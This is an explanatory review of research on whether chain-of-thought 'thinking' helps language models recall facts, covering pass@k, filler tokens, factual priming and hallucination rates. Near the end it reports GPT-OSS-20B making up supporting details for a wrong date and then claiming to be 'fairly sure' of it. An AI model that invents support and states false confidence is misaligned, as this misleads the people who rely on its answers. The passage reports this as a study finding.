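The score for a test is the average over its questions. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three answers, 56 contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Treating the observed 20% as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. That shortcut underestimates pass@3 on average.

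Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and nearly doubled the score for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. The gap often widened as k grew. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should close by 100 tries, so Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking gives access to answers that are otherwise practically out of reach.

A high pass@100 can overstate what a model knows, because one correct answer in 100 earns full credit. A model that picks at random among 50 plausible years has an 87% chance of hitting the correct year in 100 tries. More varied guessing could therefore raise pass@k without better recall. Calderon and colleagues tested this on WikiProfile by counting the questions that a model answered correctly in most of its eight replies. Six models trained to think improved on that count too, which more varied guessing alone wouldn't achieve.

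Qwen's large gain may also be partly due to its sampling settings. Gekhman and colleagues used the developer's recommended settings, which discard more of the improbable tokens when thinking is off. This makes the model's answers less varied, so it benefits less from a high k. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with the same settings in both modes.

### Simple and complex questions

If thinking helped by breaking questions into parts, complex questions should gain the most. SimpleQA Verified labels the questions that need reasoning or several steps, and about 90% are single-step. Gekhman and colleagues compared the two groups with a summary number that takes the relative gain from thinking at each k up to 100 and averages these gains with a weight of k:

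$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050}\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\left(\frac{a_k}{b_k} - 1\right)$$

Here $a_k$ is pass@k with thinking, $b_k$ is pass@k without it, and 5,050 is the sum of the weights. More than half of the weight falls on values of k above 70, so Ω mostly reflects answers that turn up rarely. Complex questions showed no sign of gaining more than simple ones. The confidence intervals of the two groups overlapped, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. There were so few complex questions that an extra benefit could have gone unnoticed. But simple questions make up most of the test and gained as well, so breaking questions down can't be the main source of the improvement.

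Thinking helps more on questions that require combining facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested GPT-5 on 800 SimpleQA questions and on FRAMES, which includes questions like which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Raising thinking effort from minimal to low increased GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES. Part of the FRAMES gain came from GPT-5 answering more often, since it had declined 75% of those questions at minimal effort.

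### "Let me think," repeated

Perhaps the content of the thinking doesn't matter and the model just needs the extra computation that comes with more tokens. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. These are its accuracies with a single answer per question:

| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
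|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the last row leaves out 25 and 39 questions, but the filler seems to have produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. On Ω, which gives more weight to high values of k, no amount of filler matched real thinking.

A model might also do better in thinking mode regardless of what the thinking contains, for instance because its training included more examples in that mode. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues ran a version where the thinking was a single "Let me think." This puts the model in thinking mode but adds hardly any computation, and the model did consistently worse than with the repeated sentence. On the Pennington question, it gave the right year after the repeated sentence and a wrong year after the single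 one.

On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and shrank at 4,000 and beyond. A model is unlikely to have seen a sentence repeated a thousand times in training, so the benefit may shrink because the input is unusual rather than because there is too much computation.

According to Gekhman and colleagues, early studies, including Wei and colleagues' original chain-of-thought paper, found no benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that newer models can use it even without reinforcement learning on written reasoning. Fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy at adding two recalled numbers from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the computation explanation, because a model can't start work on a question it hasn't read. But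 these tasks include a calculation, so the results don't show that filler improves recall itself.

The kind of filler also affects scores. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested six kinds on MMLU and ARC. Full stops worked best for the small model SmolLM on MMLU. Using more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered the scores of every model except Llama 3.1 8B.

### Recalling the neighbours of a fact

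When a question is simple, a model that thinks first tends to list candidate answers, plan a search it can't carry out, and mention related facts. It rarely works through a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve. They call this factual priming, after the effect in people, who remember a concept more easily when they have just thought of a related one.

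To test the idea, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each piece of thinking. They then removed any fact that only restated the question, and any statement that presented either the correct answer or the model's own final answer as the solution. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its thinking.

The researchers asked the model to name the 10th king of Nepal. It answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking, but when it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the 10th king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off. It still named Birendra. When they replaced the list with a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length, the model named the seventh king.

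In both tests, pass@k was much higher with the facts than with filler of equal length, even with thinking off. Computation alone can't explain the difference, since the model had just as much of it with the filler. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a list of facts worked as well as the full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

The Nepal example is a special case, because nine kings in order give the model a sequence to continue. This is more like the text-completion task in WikiProfile than a reminder from a loosely related fact. The lists could also mention the answer in another context. A stricter filter removed every fact that contained the answer, and the shorter lists helped less but still clearly more than the filler. Even this filter would miss a fact that reveals the answer without naming it, and it relies on a language model to apply the rule correctly.

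### When the recalled facts are false

The facts a model generates to remind itself of an answer can be false, and its final answer is correct less often when they are. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in all 100 pieces of thinking per question, using a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash with search for each fact. They excluded thinking that contained no facts, or that contained facts the checker couldn't judge true or false. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when all the facts were true and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

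Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They kept questions with at least ten thinking traces containing false facts and at least ten containing true facts, and dropped those the model always or never got right. For each remaining question, they plotted the share of correct answers after false facts against the share after true facts. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. The researchers take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts lower accuracy even on the same question.

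The slope is weak evidence, because chance can flatten such a line. Suppose false facts made no difference and the questions' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. If each share on the horizontal axis came from ten answers, its sampling error would have an average variance of 1/60. An ordinary fitted line, free to cross the vertical axis anywhere, would then have an expected slope of

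$$\frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/60} \approx 0.83$$

With 30 answers per share, it would be about 0.94. Each share in the experiment was based on at least ten answers, so chance probably explains only part of the result. The average difference between the two shares would be a clearer measure.

Even a large difference within questions wouldn't prove that the false facts cause the wrong answers, because a model that has already settled on a wrong answer may produce false facts to support it. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical thinking would help to distinguish these two explanations. The checker also needs more testing. People reviewed 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them, but a checker with a 14% error rate would still pass that test about one time in twenty.

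The link could be useful whatever its cause. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered only from thinking whose facts were all true, its expected accuracy would have risen from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But selecting that thinking requires a search engine, so the higher figures don't measure recall alone.

### A cue to think, and training to recall

Models trained to reason don't necessarily reason well when they need to recall a fact. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already think by default. They used free-answer questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, which is a set of real Google searches. A second model extracted one answer from each reply, and that answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

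| Model | Test | No thinking | Thinking | Thinking with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| | Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| | Natural Questions | 23.1% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| | Natural Questions | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |
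| | Natural Questions | not tested | 57.0% | 58.1% |

The cue added 0.8 points on average, and four of the eight gains were statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt infer that the models had learned to reason well about mathematics but not about facts, since the same cue slightly lowered three models' scores on MATH. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this account, because it gained 1.2 points on MATH, as much as on the factual questions.

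They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct TriviaQA answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, an increase that could be due to chance. Exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, presumably because the model also learned to give answers in the expected form.

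Training hardly changed the model's thinking. Its average length on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in quality. When the question was who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model's thinking mentioned Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility and ended with "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's entire thinking was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Training may therefore have improved direct recall more than reasoning.

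Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, obtained similar gains without written reasoning. They rewarded three instruction-tuned models for correct direct answers, and removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points. One or two answers from a trained model were as likely to include a correct one as 16 or 32 from the original, but with 256 answers each, the original models nearly caught up. Training had mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce occasionally. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the advantage of thinking often grew with more answers, but they stopped at 100, so that gap might also close eventually.

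### Why chain-of-thought once seemed useless for facts

In the earlier experiments on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and C-Eval, chain-of-thought prompting barely improved scores on factual questions and sometimes lowered them. The newer experiments differ in at least three ways: the models were trained to reason, they had to answer without multiple-choice options, and the facts were harder to recall.

The most direct evidence is for training to reason. On WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues found that prompting Gemma 3 models to reason made them more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but less consistent. Models trained to think improved on both measures, though the two groups also differ in size and training data, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Such training also isn't enough by itself, since R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to reason from a larger model, gained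 only about a point from thinking in Ma and Hewitt's tests.

Thinking probably also helps more when the model has to answer without options, since it has more to retrieve. But removing the options doesn't guarantee a benefit. Yang and colleagues used free-answer questions and found that prompted chain-of-thought helped their three models inconsistently. A direct test would be to ask one model about the same facts with and without options, each time with thinking on and off. WikiProfile's questions would allow this.

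Whether thinking helps more on harder facts depends on how the gain is measured. In WikiProfile, thinking added more points on rare facts than on popular ones. Gekhman and colleagues also report a larger Ω on SimpleQA Verified than on the easier EntityQuestions. But Ω is relative to the score without thinking, and in percentage points Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-answer accuracy rose less on SimpleQA Verified (about 7) than on EntityQuestions (about 11). Facts can also be too hard for thinking to help. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B got about 4% of SimpleQA questions right without thinking and slightly fewer with it. Thinking seems most useful for facts that a model has stored but can't easily recall, and for a strong model, an exam of well-known facts contains fewer of these.

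### More attempts and more false answers

Accuracy leaves out what happens on the other questions, where a model can either decline or give a false answer. Zhao and colleagues recorded both on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | False, thinking off | False, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal and low effort) | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
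| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer false ones when it thought first. Qwen3-8B's false answers fell because it declined far more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 42% of the questions without thinking and was right on 30% of those attempts. With thinking, it attempted 71% and was right on 32% of them. Its instructions were to answer only when sure, so without thinking it may have withheld answers that it could have recalled. Its thinking was also limited to 256 tokens, which was often too few to finish.

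Gekhman and colleagues' results use pass@k, which counts a refusal as a failure. If thinking makes a model less likely to refuse, pass@k can rise without better recall. WikiProfile's grades exclude refusals and still improve with thinking, so willingness to answer can't be the whole explanation.

Across 14 models, Zhao and colleagues found that thinking for longer did not consistently improve accuracy and often increased false answers. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate of false answers on SimpleQA by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, the model wrote "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and then wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", though the date was wrong.

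Zhao and colleagues explain the limited gains with a result from information theory:

$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$$

Here $A$ is the correct answer to question $c$, $\hat{p}$ is the trained model and $\hat{R}$ is the model's final answer. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that the final answer can't carry more information about the correct answer than the model already contains. This is compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' findings, because thinking can still help the model use information that it doesn't use when it answers directly. Once a short period of thinking has done that, further thinking adds little.

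Thinking can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3 models' answers to the same TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. Thinking corrected some wrong answers and overturned some correct ones. For example, if thinking corrected 12% of all answers and overturned 5%, accuracy would rise by 7 points, but the score alone would not show the 5% that became wrong. Some reversals may be due to chance, since two sampled answers can differ even in the same mode.

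Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports more false answers from reasoning models than from others, but more thinking didn't raise the rate within a model. GPT-OSS-20B had a lower rate at medium effort than at low, but it often ran past the length limit at medium effort, which may have affected the result. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) instead links factual errors to training, reporting more of them in reasoning models trained with only reinforcement learning or only fine-tuning on examples, and better results in those trained with both.
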